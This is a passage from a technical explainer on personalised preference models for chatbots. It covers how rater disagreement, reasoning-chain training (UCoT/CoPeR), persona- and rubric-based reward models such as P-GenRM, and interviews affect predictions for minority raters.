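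The cause of a disagreement also matters. Pan and colleagues list long-windedness, unclear tasks and refusals on safety grounds among the causes in MultiPref. A dislike of long replies is probably a stable taste that a personalised model could learn. When the task is unclear, two raters may have guessed differently about what the user wanted, and their IDs won't help the model much.

Low disagreement doesn't prove that raters are alike. Ali and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who compared 21 language models with 15,000 people in five countries and found that the models' preferences varied much less than the people's. If all the replies raters can choose from reflect similar values, raters with different values can't show that difference through their choices.

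There is also a trade-off between the number of raters and the amount of data from each. Ali and colleagues had over a thousand raters, but each judged only five replies. That is enough to compare groups but not to learn what one person likes. Dong and colleagues similarly consider PRISM, a dataset of ratings from a diverse set of people, too small to model individual raters well.

Some ways of scoring a model on contested items don't measure whether it neglects minority raters. For example, Pan and colleagues propose a measure that scores a model best when it gives each reply a 50% chance whenever raters disagree. This discourages false confidence, but a model could get a perfect score without predicting any individual rater's choice.

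Ali and colleagues tested whether keeping disagreement in the training data helps. They trained models on toxicity ratings and had GPT-4o-mini grade the toxicity of the models' output. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, compared with 0.158 for the majority vote. They conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal. But averaging the ratings, which also erases who disagreed, reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much. The problem with majority voting may be that it discards how strongly people felt. Lower toxicity in a single shared model also doesn't show that minority raters were better served.

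### When information about the rater helps

Personalised models gain more on datasets with more room for personalisation. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, the gains were largest on P-SOUPS and small on TL;DR, where nearly all methods performed about equally well. A separate model for each user was a strong baseline, and the best method that also learned from other users improved on it by up to 6%. However, personalisation reduced performance on safety tests for some datasets.

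Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) found less benefit when they evaluated personalised preference models on three datasets in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*. According to Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, baselines without personalisation often matched or exceeded the personalised methods in that study, both at predicting preferences and in the quality of the resulting replies. This could happen because the datasets offer little room for personalisation or because the methods fail to use it.

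Kang offers a theory of when data from different users make personalisation efficient. In his model, a user's score for a reply is a weighted sum of features, such as warmth and detail. All users share the features, but each has their own weights. The system has to learn both the features and the weights from people's choices. His condition, user diversity, is that the users' weights together cover every combination of features that could change which reply is best.

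A rater with unusual preferences can improve what the model learns about replies in general. Suppose every rater cares about warmth twice as much as detail. Their choices reveal only the total, 2 × warmth + detail, and a reply could reach the same total by being warm or by being detailed. More ratings from the same people wouldn't separate the two features, but ratings from someone who cares only about detail would.

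Kang proves that if the condition holds, the total error of a simple learner that always acts on its current estimates stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. If the condition fails, the worst-case error of every learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. He describes user diversity as necessary and sufficient for efficient learning.

The claim that diversity is necessary has weaker support than the claim that it is sufficient. Kang assumes that each user's best reply beats every alternative by a fixed margin, which may exclude many of the cases where users aren't diverse enough. Diversity is not among the stated assumptions of his theorem about learning from a fixed dataset, the usual situation for a preference model. His main simulation uses ten artificial users who satisfy the diversity condition, and error leveled off as predicted,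 but he reports no matching run with users who are too similar to satisfy it.

The condition is also hard to check in practice because Kang's diagnostic uses the users' true weights, which are known only in a simulation. A developer with real raters can more easily train a pooled model and a personalised one on the same data and compare the two models rater by rater.

That comparison is essential because a preference model can do fairly well on a personalised test without special training. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a general-purpose preference model with 7 billion parameters scored 66% to 75%, depending on the domain. The best model tested, Google's Gemini-3-Flash, did not exceed 76% in any domain. So 70% accuracy on such a test is weak evidence that a model has learned anything about individual people.

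Shuffling the rater IDs before training is another useful check. If a personalised model does just as well with shuffled IDs, its advantage over the pooled model must come from something other than information about individual raters, such as extra parameters or longer training. A third baseline, a pooled model with one adjustable number per rater for harshness, would show how much of the gain comes from preferences rather than harshness. On data like ESConv, harshness might account for most of the gain.

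Even a real gain in predicting raters' choices may not lead to better replies. Rezk and colleagues point out that training a separate chatbot for every user is usually too expensive, so developers may instead use the preference model to guide a shared chatbot token by token as it writes. The preference model must then score unfinished sentences, but the usual accuracy test covers only complete replies. They find that accuracy on complete replies is a very poor way to choose a preference model for this purpose. A developer who plans to use one this way should also ask minority raters to judge the guided chatbot's replies.

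## How to write and train on a reasoning chain for each rating

A two-star rating shows that someone was unhappy with a reply, but not why. To try to explain each rating in ESConv, their emotional-support dataset, Fu and colleagues use a language model to write a short reasoning chain for it. They then train a smaller model to write a similar chain before it predicts a score. They call their prompt UCoT (User-specific Chain-of-Thought) and the chains used as training targets CoPeR (Chain-of-Personalized-Reasoning).

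### The UCoT prompt

The prompt contains the conversation up to the supporter's reply, a label for the help-seeker's problem and a label for their emotion. It explains the five-point scale and the split between low and high scores. The model must then reason from the help-seeker's perspective in four steps of one sentence each:

1. Infer what the help-seeker wants, from their last message and the conversation before it.
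2. Name the supporter's main strategy, choosing from seven options (such as asking a question, reflecting feelings or making suggestions) or "others".
3. Judge whether the support matched what the help-seeker wanted.
4. Justify how satisfied the help-seeker is likely to be, considering empathy, relevance and anything else that matters, and then give the score.

Fu and colleagues base these steps on earlier findings that satisfaction depends on recognising what a user wants and responding in a way that fits. The prompt therefore includes a theory of satisfaction, which suits the three friends who wanted company, advice and comfort. But people also rate replies lower for being too long or badly worded, and only the fourth step allows for such reasons.

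### From a real score to a training target

To create the CoPeR chains, Fu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, the same conversation and labels plus the score the help-seeker gave. The first three steps stay the same, but in the fourth the model explains the known score instead of predicting it.

Supplying the score is useful because GPT-4.1-mini was often wrong when it had to predict scores with the UCoT prompt, so many of its chains would have supported the wrong score. A developer could instead keep only the chains that reached the right score without being given it, but that would remove the ratings that are hardest to predict, which probably include many from minority raters.

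In one of the paper's examples, a help-seeker describes a second-shift job they held for 14 months. They drank a lot before going to bed at about 1 a.m., which disturbed their sleep and left them tired the next day. The supporter expresses understanding and asks whether the help-seeker lost the job because of this. The help-seeker rates the reply two stars.

In its first sentence, GPT-4.1-mini infers that the help-seeker wanted to share their experience and perhaps find some understanding. In the second, it labels the supporter's strategy as a question, which agrees with the dataset's label. In the third, it describes the match as partial, because the supporter showed some understanding but turned from the help-seeker's feelings to the job loss. In the fourth, it attributes the score of 2 to a lack of empathy and a narrow focus on the job, which may have felt dismissive.

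The smaller model then trains on this example. Its input is the conversation, the two labels and the UCoT prompt, without the score. Its target output is the four sentences followed by the score of 2.

In another example, a help-seeker says their night will get worse. The supporter asks whether they expect to be upset and whether they fear for their physical safety, and receives five stars. GPT-4.1-mini again labels the strategy as a question, but this time describes the questions as gentle and caring.

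Both explanations are plausible, but GPT-4.1-mini could probably have explained the opposite scores too. It could have written that the question about the job showed concern about a serious consequence, and that the question about safety seemed alarming. The smaller model has to learn which kind of explanation to write without being given the score.

### The two parts of the loss

Training uses the ordinary loss for supervised fine-tuning, which Fu and colleagues write in two parts:

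loss = −Σ log G(a_t | c + p, a_1 … a_(t−1)) − log G(s | c + p, a_1 … a_T)

G is the model's probability for a token, given everything before it. The conversation is c, the UCoT prompt is p, the chain's tokens are a_1 to a_T, and the score is s. The sum trains the model to write the reasoning, and the last term trains it to predict the score once the chain is complete.

The chain makes up nearly all of this loss. The chain about the job has roughly 120 words, or perhaps 150 tokens. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.7, the chain contributes 150 × 0.357 = 53.5. A score token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, about 1% of the total. The model is therefore mostly trained to imitate GPT-4.1-mini's sentences, including stock phrases that have little to do with the person.

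The score term may also teach the model less than it appears to. In every chain that Fu and colleagues print, the fourth step already states the score, so the model can reduce this term by copying the number. The model actually predicts the score when it writes the fourth step, or even the third, where a "partial" match tends to go with a lower score. A developer could remove the number from the fourth step, or give the final score more weight in the loss, and test whether accuracy improves.

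During training, the model predicts each token from GPT-4.1-mini's version of the preceding text. After training, it predicts each token from the text it has generated itself. If it misidentifies what the help-seeker wants in the first step, that mistake may affect both its judgement of the match and its score.

Sampling settings can also remove less common judgements from the trained model's output. Fu and colleagues sample tokens at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and keep only the most likely tokens that together reach 85% of the probability. Suppose that, at the decisive word in the third step, the model gives "matched" a probability of 80% and "partially" 20%. If the software applies the temperature first, as is common, "matched" rises to 88% and the cutoff eliminates "partially".

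The outputs would therefore always show a help-seeker as satisfied, even if they had a one-in-five chance of being disappointed. A model trained on scores alone can have the same problem. To avoid it, a developer can sample many outputs at a temperature of 1, without the cutoff, and count how often each score appears.

The training needs little hardware. Fu and colleagues used a single graphics card to train Llama-3-8B with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original weights and trains only small added matrices.

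### What is personal about the chain

The model receives only the conversation, the problem label and the emotion label. Despite the method's name, it gets no user ID or record of the person's past ratings, and it trains on everyone's ratings together. It is still a pooled model by the definition used so far, though with longer training targets.

A chain can capture what someone wants in the current conversation only as far as their words and the labels reveal it. If the three friends have the same labels as well as the same messages, the model must give all three the same probability of a two-star rating, and any difference between its predictions would come from random sampling. It could tell the friends apart only if their earlier messages showed that one wanted advice and another comfort.

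The labels can strongly influence the chain. In one printed dialogue, a help-seeker reports doing fairly well and staying with family for the holidays. GPT-4.1-mini's chain refers to the help-seeker's stress about academic pressure, which appears nowhere in the printed dialogue and probably comes from the problem label. A deployed chatbot would have no such labels unless it inferred them or asked users for them.

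The model also has no direct information about how harshly someone scores. This is a serious gap for ESConv, where harshness is the main difference between the minority and the majority.

In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how much past ratings can help predict new ones. Chinese users planned trips, recipes, gifts or courses of study with an assistant and rated its replies. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, predicted these ratings with and without a written summary of how each user had rated replies on other kinds of task.

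On a subset of 20 users, the summary raised F1 on dissatisfied turns from 0.05 to 0.35 and quadratic weighted kappa from 0.07 to 0.28. Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement between scores, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, and it penalises large errors more than small ones.

The summary covers both a user's scoring habits and their requirements, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Another result suggests that scoring habits matter a great deal. Across all 90 users, a baseline that reused the scores a user had given to similar past turns reached a kappa of 0.30, while the best language-model judge without any history reached 0.20.

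A developer could try a small version of this on ESConv. Help-seekers give about five scores in each conversation, so the prompt could include that person's earlier scores. The Kyoto prompts don't include them.

### How much the prompt and the chains improve accuracy

Fu and colleagues compared three set-ups on the test data. The base prompt gives the same conversation and labels as UCoT but asks only for a score. The table shows macro F1, with F1 on low ratings in brackets.

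| Model | Base prompt | UCoT prompt | UCoT prompt and CoPeR targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, not fine-tuned | 0.38 (0.27) | 0.34 (0.28) | – |
| Llama-3-8B, not fine-tuned | 0.52 (0.34) | 0.53 (0.26) | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini, not fine-tuned | 0.53 (0.40) | 0.47 (0.38) | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.52 (0.28) | 0.53 (0.18) | 0.56 (0.27) |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 0.53 (0.24) | 0.56 (0.27) | 0.58 (0.30) |

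For comparison, random guesses that say "low" as often as low ratings really occur would have a macro F1 of about 0.50.

Prompting alone is unreliable. It lowers macro F1 from 0.53 to 0.47 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.38 to 0.34 for the smallest model, and barely changes it for Llama-3-8B. Fu and colleagues suggest that the steps constrain a model's reasoning too much if the model hasn't been trained on the task.

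The F1 scores suggest that the prompt changes how strict a model is, in a direction that is hard to predict. If 18.5% of the test ratings are low, as in the full dataset, GPT-4.1-mini must have predicted "low" for about half of the replies with the base prompt and nearly two thirds with UCoT. Having to check for a mismatch may have led it to find more fault. Llama-3-8B's share of "low" predictions fell from about 43% to 24%.

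Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B scores 0.53 with the base prompt, 0.56 with UCoT and 0.58 with CoPeR. The UCoT prompt asks for reasoning steps, but the training targets contain only the score, so the model presumably learns to skip the steps. More than half of the improvement therefore came from changing the prompt, probably without any written reasoning. For the smaller Llama model, most of the improvement came with the reasoning chains.

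By the same kind of estimate, the chains mainly reduced false alarms. All three fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B find only about a quarter of the low ratings, but the share of "low" predictions that are correct rises from about 23% with the base prompt to about 34% with CoPeR. A random "low" guess would be correct 18.5% of the time.

Fine-tuning did not improve F1 on low ratings, which was highest for GPT-4.1-mini with the base prompt. A developer who wants to find as many dissatisfied users as possible, and can tolerate many false alarms, might do better with that simple set-up.

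Low ratings are hard to predict partly because most of them are mild. Fu and colleagues report score distributions in which about five in six low ratings in ESConv are threes. For most low ratings, the model therefore has to distinguish a three from a four or five, and the text may contain little evidence of the difference.

The differences between the fine-tuned models are also small for the amount of data. The test portion has perhaps 130 low ratings, which gives macro F1 a standard error of about 0.02, so the gap between 0.56 and 0.58 could easily be chance. Fu and colleagues used one dataset and one random seed, so we can't tell how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training. The three set-ups come out in the same order for both sizes of Llama, which is mildly encouraging.

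### Minority users did not gain from training on the chains

Fu and colleagues also report results by group for Llama-3-8B on the validation data, using the 60% rule to define the minority. These results are from before they train separate models for the two groups.

| Fine-tuned version | Minority macro F1 | Majority macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base prompt | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| UCoT prompt, score-only targets | 0.42 | 0.55 |
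| UCoT prompt, CoPeR targets | 0.41 | 0.56 |

The minority's improvement came with the prompt, and the chains added nothing to it. With the chains, F1 on the minority's low ratings fell from 0.36 to 0.29, while F1 on its high ratings rose from 0.49 to 0.53.

This doesn't show that the chains did harm. Judging by the F1 scores, the UCoT version predicted "low" for about a quarter of the minority's ratings, and about 63% of those predictions were right. Random guesses would have been right just as often, since about 63% of the minority's ratings are low. The chain-trained version predicted "low" for about a sixth of the ratings, and about 70% of those predictions were right. Its "low" predictions were perhaps slightly more accurate, but the validation data probably contains fewer than 150 minority ratings, too few to be sure.

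All three versions do worse for minority users than tossing a coin for each rating, which would give a macro F1 of about 0.49. The coin would do much worse for the majority, at about 0.39. The models get their better results for the majority by predicting "high" most of the time, and they have no information about when a harsh scorer is giving the rating.

No independent replication of these experiments seems to have appeared by October 2026, but related studies bear on parts of the method. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), a study of personalised research assistants, found that general-purpose language models predicted real users' satisfaction unreliably. Neither adding examples to the prompt nor simplifying the question helped. The study recommends training dedicated models on real users' data, which fits the Kyoto finding that prompting is not enough.

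In other settings, a written intermediate step can help even without training. *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews* (Ryu and Yanaka, 2025) found that models predicted ratings better if they first wrote a hypothetical review, and that reviews written by the user improved predictions significantly. The intermediate step may be useful because the person's own words give the model evidence about them to reason from.

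*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) cites the Kyoto paper but tests a different approach, looking for signs of dissatisfaction in what users write next. Users were dissatisfied in 17.8% of cases in its English ChatGPT conversations, so random guessing would score 17.8% on the paper's measure, the area under the precision–recall curve. Without task-specific training or examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 20.3% from the chatbot's reply alone and 25.9% from the user's next message alone.

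The best methods, including a small model the researchers trained for the task, reached about 33%, so using a newer general-purpose model doesn't remove the difficulty. The Kyoto model gets more of the conversation as input, but it has to predict the rating before the user responds.

### A reason that people can dispute

A chain can be useful even if it adds little accuracy, because people can read it and disagree with it. If a model outputs only a 2 for the reply about the lost job, nobody can tell why. If it also writes that the help-seeker wanted sympathy, the help-seeker can answer that they wanted advice on sleeping better.

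The developer can then replace the first sentence of the chain with that correction and have the model rewrite the remaining steps. The correction can change the predicted score and can also make for a better training example, since it comes from the person who gave the rating. Fu and colleagues suggest collecting users' own intents and explanations in future work, and the dataset that Wang and colleagues use already includes users' reasons for low scores.

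This benefit depends on someone checking the chain. GPT-4.1-mini wrote its explanations without access to the help-seekers' thoughts, so some may be wrong, and a fluent but mistaken explanation may persuade a reader who would have questioned a number alone.

Developers can also use chains to find out why predictions fail, by checking a sample of wrong predictions for the first step that goes wrong. If most errors begin with misreading the help-seeker's intent, the chatbot may need to ask people what they want before it responds. If the first three steps look right and only the score is off, the rater may be harsher or more generous than most, and better reasoning would probably not help.

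## How to build reasoning chains from a rater's history or own words

The Kyoto model has no information about a rater from outside the current conversation. A developer can get such information from the rater's past choices, a short statement of what they want, or an interview.

| Source | What the developer needs | Main cost | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past choices | At least three to five earlier choices, stored with a rater ID | The model has to guess the reasons behind them | People who return often |
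| Stated profile | A few sentences from the person | Statements can be vague, or may not fit the current question | New users, and people with a firm requirement such as privacy |
| Interview | A guided dialogue about concrete examples | Several minutes of each person's time | Small groups, unfamiliar questions and high-stakes decisions |

The sources also work together. A chatbot could ask new users for a short statement, then add their choices as these accumulate.

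### Personas written from past choices

A choice between two replies shows which one a person preferred, but not why. Someone who picked a short, friendly reply over a long, formal one may have liked the length or the tone. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, have a language model guess the reasons and check its guesses against the person's other choices. Their method has three steps:

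1. For each past pair of replies, the model explains which one the person might prefer and then makes a prediction. The method discards explanations that led to a wrong prediction. It repeats this ten times on random subsets of the choices, and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts some choices it held back.
2. The model condenses those explanations into a short description of the person, called a persona.
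3. With the persona in its prompt, the model repeats the first step to find the most useful past choices. The final prompt contains the persona and these examples.

The check in the first step is weak when a rater has made few choices, and 5 to 15 is typical here. Suppose the method holds back three choices. A set of explanations that is no better than guessing has a one-in-eight chance of predicting all three. With ten such sets, there is a 74% chance that at least one will.

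To test the method, Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench from human choices collected in PRISM and on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous models. They kept users with at least five comparisons and favoured comparisons on which five language-model judges disagreed.

With no information about the user, Llama-3.3-70B predicted 57% of the Chatbot Arena choices and 54% of the PRISM choices. The full method raised this to 62% and 57%. Past examples without a persona did at least as well, at 62% and 58%, while a persona without examples gave 54% on both. A smaller Llama model seemed to benefit from the persona alone on Chatbot Arena, but the margin of error there is about four points. A developer who replaces a person's choices with a summary may therefore lose the more useful information.

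One reason may be that many personas would fit almost anyone. GPT-4o-mini judged 56% of the 70B model's personas a strong match for what their users had said they wanted, but it also accepted about 47% of personas when they were paired with users at random.

In a test on Chatbot Arena that used between two and fifteen of a rater's past choices, each extra choice added about 0.8 points of accuracy.

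A pooled Bradley–Terry model still did much better. Ryan and colleagues fine-tuned it on thousands of other comparisons from the same two collections, and it reached 71% and 64% without any information about the individual user. Adding personas changed its results by less than the margin of error. Beating an untrained judge is therefore not enough to justify personalisation.

### Personas that change with the question

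A single persona also ignores the fact that people want different things at different times. Someone may prefer short answers while driving and expressive ones in casual conversation. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, present a preference model from Alibaba that writes a new persona for each query. It reads the query, the two candidate replies and three of the person's past choices, then works through four steps:

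1. It describes the person and what they probably want in this situation.
2. It turns the description into a rubric, which is a list of criteria with weights that add up to 100.
3. It scores each reply from 1 to 10 on every criterion.
4. It multiplies the scores by the weights and adds them up.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rubric for the friend who wanted comfort gives 60 points to warmth, 25 to practical help and 15 to brevity. If the comforting reply scores 9, 3 and 7, its total is 0.60 × 9 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.15 × 7 = 7.2. The reply about the trip scores 4, 8 and 7, for a total of 5.45. For the friend who wanted advice, the model could swap the weights for warmth and practical help. The same scores then give the comforting reply 5.1 and the trip reply 6.85. The rubric shows that the two friends may agree about what each reply is like and differ only in what matters to them.

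Zhang and colleagues show two chains for one real user. The rubric for a music request gives 10 points to variety. The rubric for a question about whether people are responsible for their immoral actions has no separate criterion for variety but gives 15 points to philosophical engagement.

The second chain also contains a contradiction that a developer would miss by looking only at the final scores. According to the chain, the user's weight on "values" jumps to 30 for ethical topics, but the chain then gives values and tone a weight of 5.

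### Training a model to write the rubric

Zhang and colleagues train P-GenRM in three stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI's o3 writes example chains from a person's past choices and any stated wishes, and Llama learns to imitate the chains that pass a filter. Unlike GPT-4.1-mini in the CoPeR method, o3 isn't given the right answer, so the filter probably removes many of the hardest cases.

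The second stage uses reinforcement learning, and the model now has to infer the person's wishes from past choices alone. The reward for a chain has two parts:

reward = 0.5 × process + 1.0 × outcome

The outcome score is 1 if the chain scores the reply the person chose above the other one, and 0 otherwise. For the process score, another language model rates from 0 to 1 how well the chain covers the person's stated wishes. A badly formatted chain loses 0.1. If a person has stated no wishes, a language model infers some from their history, so the process score only measures whether two models made similar guesses.

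A correct prediction with a process score of 0.6 gets a reward of 1.3, and a correct prediction that covers none of the wishes gets 1.0. A wrong prediction that covers all of them gets 0.5, so a wrong prediction always gets a lower reward than a correct one. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several chains for the same case and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. When every chain in the group predicts correctly, their rewards differ only by process score.

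The third stage switches off the process reward and gradually raises the share of difficult cases. The table shows the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter version after each stage.

| Training so far | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.8% | 57.1% |
| Reinforcement learning added | 71.1% | 63.8% |
| Difficult cases added | 72.7% | 65.3% |

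Leaving out the process reward in the second stage lowered scores by only about one point on each dataset, which on Chatbot Arena is less than the standard error. Most of the improvement came from example chains and from rewarding correct predictions, and there is only weak evidence that rewarding good reasons improves predictions.

Across two model sizes and two datasets, P-GenRM was on average 2.31 percentage points more accurate than the strongest earlier method, a fine-tuned preference model with SynthesizeMe personas, and 3.1 points more accurate than the plain pooled model. The gains on PRISM are more reliable than those on Chatbot Arena because the standard errors are one point or less on PRISM and about two points on Chatbot Arena.

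These gains depend on having enough history. On Chatbot Arena, P-GenRM reached 60% with one past choice, 65% with two and 73% with three, and a fourth choice added nothing. The pooled model of the same size reached 67%. On these figures, the pooled model is the better option for a new user until that person has made three choices.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that P-GenRM works well for new users on a different dataset, LaMP-QA, which consists of questions from the StackExchange websites. They gave it three past questions per user, had it rank six language models by their answers, and compared the result with a reference ranking. The average rank correlation over three topics was 0.638, against 0.619 for a far larger general-purpose model. With only six models to rank, the smallest possible change in one topic's correlation is about 0.057, which would shift the average by about 0.019,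 the whole difference between the two results. Three language models produced the reference ranking, with no users involved.

In another experiment, training an 8-billion-parameter chatbot with P-GenRM on Chatbot Arena data raised its average score from 2.95 to 3.35 out of 5. Three language-model judges gave the scores, based on how well the replies suited each user. An ordinary 70-billion-parameter model scored 3.16. This is a promising sign that better prediction can lead to better replies, though only real users could confirm it.

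### When similar users outvote the person

A single chain may be wrong about the person, so P-GenRM can write several for the same query and average their scores. It can also add scores based on similar users. Zhang and colleagues sort users into 50 groups by the wording of their personas, then adjust each group's centre to help predict its members' choices. For a new query, the system finds the most similar users in the nearest group and scores the replies as if each of them had asked. These extra scores are the model's predictions, since the similar users never saw the replies.

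Equation 9 in the paper combines the two sets of scores. With m chains for the person and n similar users, the final score of a reply is:

score = (1/m) × (sum of the m scores for the person) + (1/n) × (sum of the n scores for similar users)

Each sum is averaged before the two are added, so the similar users together always carry the same weight as the person, no matter how many chains the person has.

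This does little harm for a typical user, but it can reverse the prediction for an unusual one. For example, the model might write 16 chains for the friend who wanted comfort, and add scores for 8 similar users who would rather have the trip.

| | Comforting reply | Trip reply |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the person's 16 scores | 7 | 5 |
| Average of the 8 similar users' scores | 5 | 8 |
| Final score under equation 9 | 12 | 13 |
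| Average of all 24 scores | 6.3 | 6.0 |

The person prefers comfort by two points and the similar users prefer the trip by three, so equation 9 gives the trip as the result. It reverses the person's preference whenever the similar users prefer the other option by a larger margin. Averaging all 24 scores would have kept the person's preference here, because it gives the person two thirds of the weight.

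The system assigns everyone to the nearest of 50 groups, even someone who is far from all of them, so the users it treats as similar to an unusual person may not be very similar. Minority raters are most at risk of this poor matching, which is the averaging problem of pooled models on a smaller scale.

Using 16 chains and 8 similar users raised accuracy to 75.9% on Chatbot Arena and 68.1% on PRISM, an average gain of 2.99 points over a single chain. But using 32 chains for the person, with no similar users, reached 75.6% and 67.7%. These differences are well within the standard errors, so the main benefit of similar users may be to save some computing.

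Similar users were a poor substitute for the person. Scores from eight similar users alone gave 66.9% and 57.7% accuracy, well below a single chain. Sixteen chains with sixteen similar users also did slightly worse than a single chain. Similar users have the same total weight whether there are eight or sixteen, so the later additions were presumably less similar. A developer who worries about minority raters can leave similar users out and lose very little accuracy.

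Zhang and colleagues checked whether P-GenRM is less accurate for small groups. On PRISM, its accuracy was 65.3% overall and 65.2% when every group counted equally. The larger pooled model's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 60.6% on the same comparison, as the averaging argument would predict. But the groups come from personas that the model wrote, which may not capture how rare someone's preferences are. The P-GenRM figures also match those for the version without similar users, so the check doesn't cover the step that could reverse a preference.

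### Criteria that fit everyone

A criterion can fit every choice a person has made without distinguishing that person from others. For example, "The reply is clear and polite" would fit most people's choices. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by rewarding criteria that separate one person's text from imitations of it.

The criteria come from a person's writing rather than their ratings. A model reads some of the person's old product reviews, Reddit posts or headlines and proposes yes-or-no criteria. It keeps a criterion only if the person's sampled texts consistently satisfy it. Reinforcement learning then favours criteria that the person's next text satisfies better than other models' versions of that text do.

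Without that last contrast, the criteria did not separate real users' Amazon reviews from a plain language model's, since every review from both met all of the user's criteria. With the contrast, 93% of the users' own reviews met all the criteria, compared with 27% of the plain model's. But 91% of the best imitator's reviews also met them, so the criteria mostly excluded text written with little attempt to sound like the user.

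A developer working with ratings could also test each criterion in a P-GenRM rubric on replies that most people like but this person rejected. A criterion that favours those replies probably describes the majority's preferences.

The method doesn't transfer completely. How people write is an uncertain guide to what they like to read. For example, someone who posts two-line comments may want long answers. The consistency rule also removes preferences that apply only in some situations, such as wanting short answers while driving.

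Evidence is mixed on whether personas should adapt to the situation. Zhang and colleagues used their own prompt to have o3 write a persona for each query. This beat the fixed SynthesizeMe persona by 5.4 points on PRISM but only 1.4 on Chatbot Arena. Their printed prompt also includes the user's stated wishes and ratings of what matters to them, which PRISM collects. That extra information may explain part of the larger gain on PRISM.

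### What a stated preference leaves out

A person with no history can still say what they want. Using their own words avoids guessing at the reasons behind past choices, but people rarely state every consequence of a preference. *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who isn't comfortable sharing their real-time location and asks how to keep their family updated. A chatbot might suggest a service that sends a location pin whenever the person arrives somewhere. This respects the literal request, but the service would create a record of the person's movements, which may be what they want to avoid.

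To train models to detect such problems, Li and colleagues built DeepPref, a dataset of 3,000 pairs of preferences and questions on 20 topics, including personal finance and healthcare. A language model plays several experts who explore different ways to reason about each question. Another model then writes a critique of every step and scores the step on how well it serves the stated preference and avoids risks.

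They use this data to train Pers-GenPRM, a preference model that reads the stated preference, the question and the reasoning so far. For each step, it writes a critique and then a score. As in the CoPeR method, the training loss has one part for the text and one for the score that follows it. Unlike CoPeR, Pers-GenPRM judges the reply step by step, so a developer can see where the reasoning went wrong.

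These step scores can train a chatbot even when several replies reach equally good conclusions. If two replies recommend a safe way to update the family, but only one considers the stored record of locations, they would get the same score for their conclusions, but the more careful reply would get a higher score for its steps.

The reported gains are small. On the paper's main accuracy measure, the full method reached 84.7% on DeepPref, compared with 83.3% for supervised fine-tuning and 83.7% for ordinary GRPO. With 300 test cases, the standard error of each figure is about two points. In a human evaluation of ten-turn conversations, the full method averaged 3.92 out of 5 for fit with the user, and the best alternative averaged 3.86. These tests cover the trained chatbot, so they don't show whether Pers-GenPRM's critiques predict what a particular person would think.

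We can't answer that question with DeepPref either, because its scores don't come from real raters. A language model infers what a preference implies, and its reading will probably match what most people who state that preference mean. Someone who objects only to live tracking might be happy with a pin on arrival. For this person, the "deeper" reading is wrong, and the chatbot would do better to ask.

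Real people's stated wishes have some predictive value. In a trial on 15% of the PRISM data, Zhang and colleagues found that o3 predicted 62.4% of choices with no information about the user and 64.2% when the prompt included the style of answer the user had asked for. With demographic details instead, it predicted 63.3%. It predicted 66.2% when the prompt combined an inferred persona, the stated style and the user's own ratings of what matters. The published prompts for stated style and demographics also contain past choices, which may account for part of the improvement.

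### Letting people work out what they want

Using raters' past choices or written statements means assuming that they already know their preferences. On unfamiliar questions, people may form preferences only when they start to think about examples. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) use an interview to help people do this.

The system groups possible behaviours of an AI agent by similarity and shows the person a typical example from each group. The person says what they think of each one and why. A language model, GPT-3.5 in the experiments, then suggests which features the person seems to rely on and names others they might consider. The person replies and can revise their view.

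Next, the system finds the example with the highest uncertainty, computed as 1 minus the gap between the probabilities it gives the two labels. If it gives "respectful" 55% and "disrespectful" 45%, the uncertainty is 0.90, while 95% and 5% would give 0.10. It shows the person that example and adds their answer to the record. The finished preference model is a language model with the whole conversation in its prompt, so it needs no training on the person's data.

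Blair and colleagues ran two studies with participants from the University of Waterloo. In the first, 21 people judged whether an agent that gathers apples among orchards with different owners behaved respectfully. In the second, 9 people decided what a self-driving car should do when every option could harm someone. After the dialogue, each participant labelled 50 scenarios used to test the models.

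The interview-based models were 9–12% more accurate than a baseline that collected examples with explanations but skipped the reflective dialogue. They also needed fewer examples than small neural networks trained on participants' labels.

It isn't clear that reflection caused the improvement. The dialogue also gives the model more text about the person, and a longer questionnaire might have done the same. Participants labelled the test scenarios after the dialogue, so if it changed their minds, a model that had read it would have an advantage over one that hadn't.

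Whether a change in a rater's judgement during the dialogue is good depends on what the developer wants to measure. A rater who has considered more aspects of a question may hold a view they would stand by for longer. But the language model determines which other features are mentioned, and it could steer an unusual rater towards common opinions. A developer could check for this by recording judgements before and after the dialogue and comparing whether minority raters shift towards the majority.

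An interview has an advantage for minority raters because it doesn't depend on finding other people like them. But it is too much work for casual users, and the studies tested 30 people on simulated behaviour rather than chatbot replies.

### Separating personal fit from general quality

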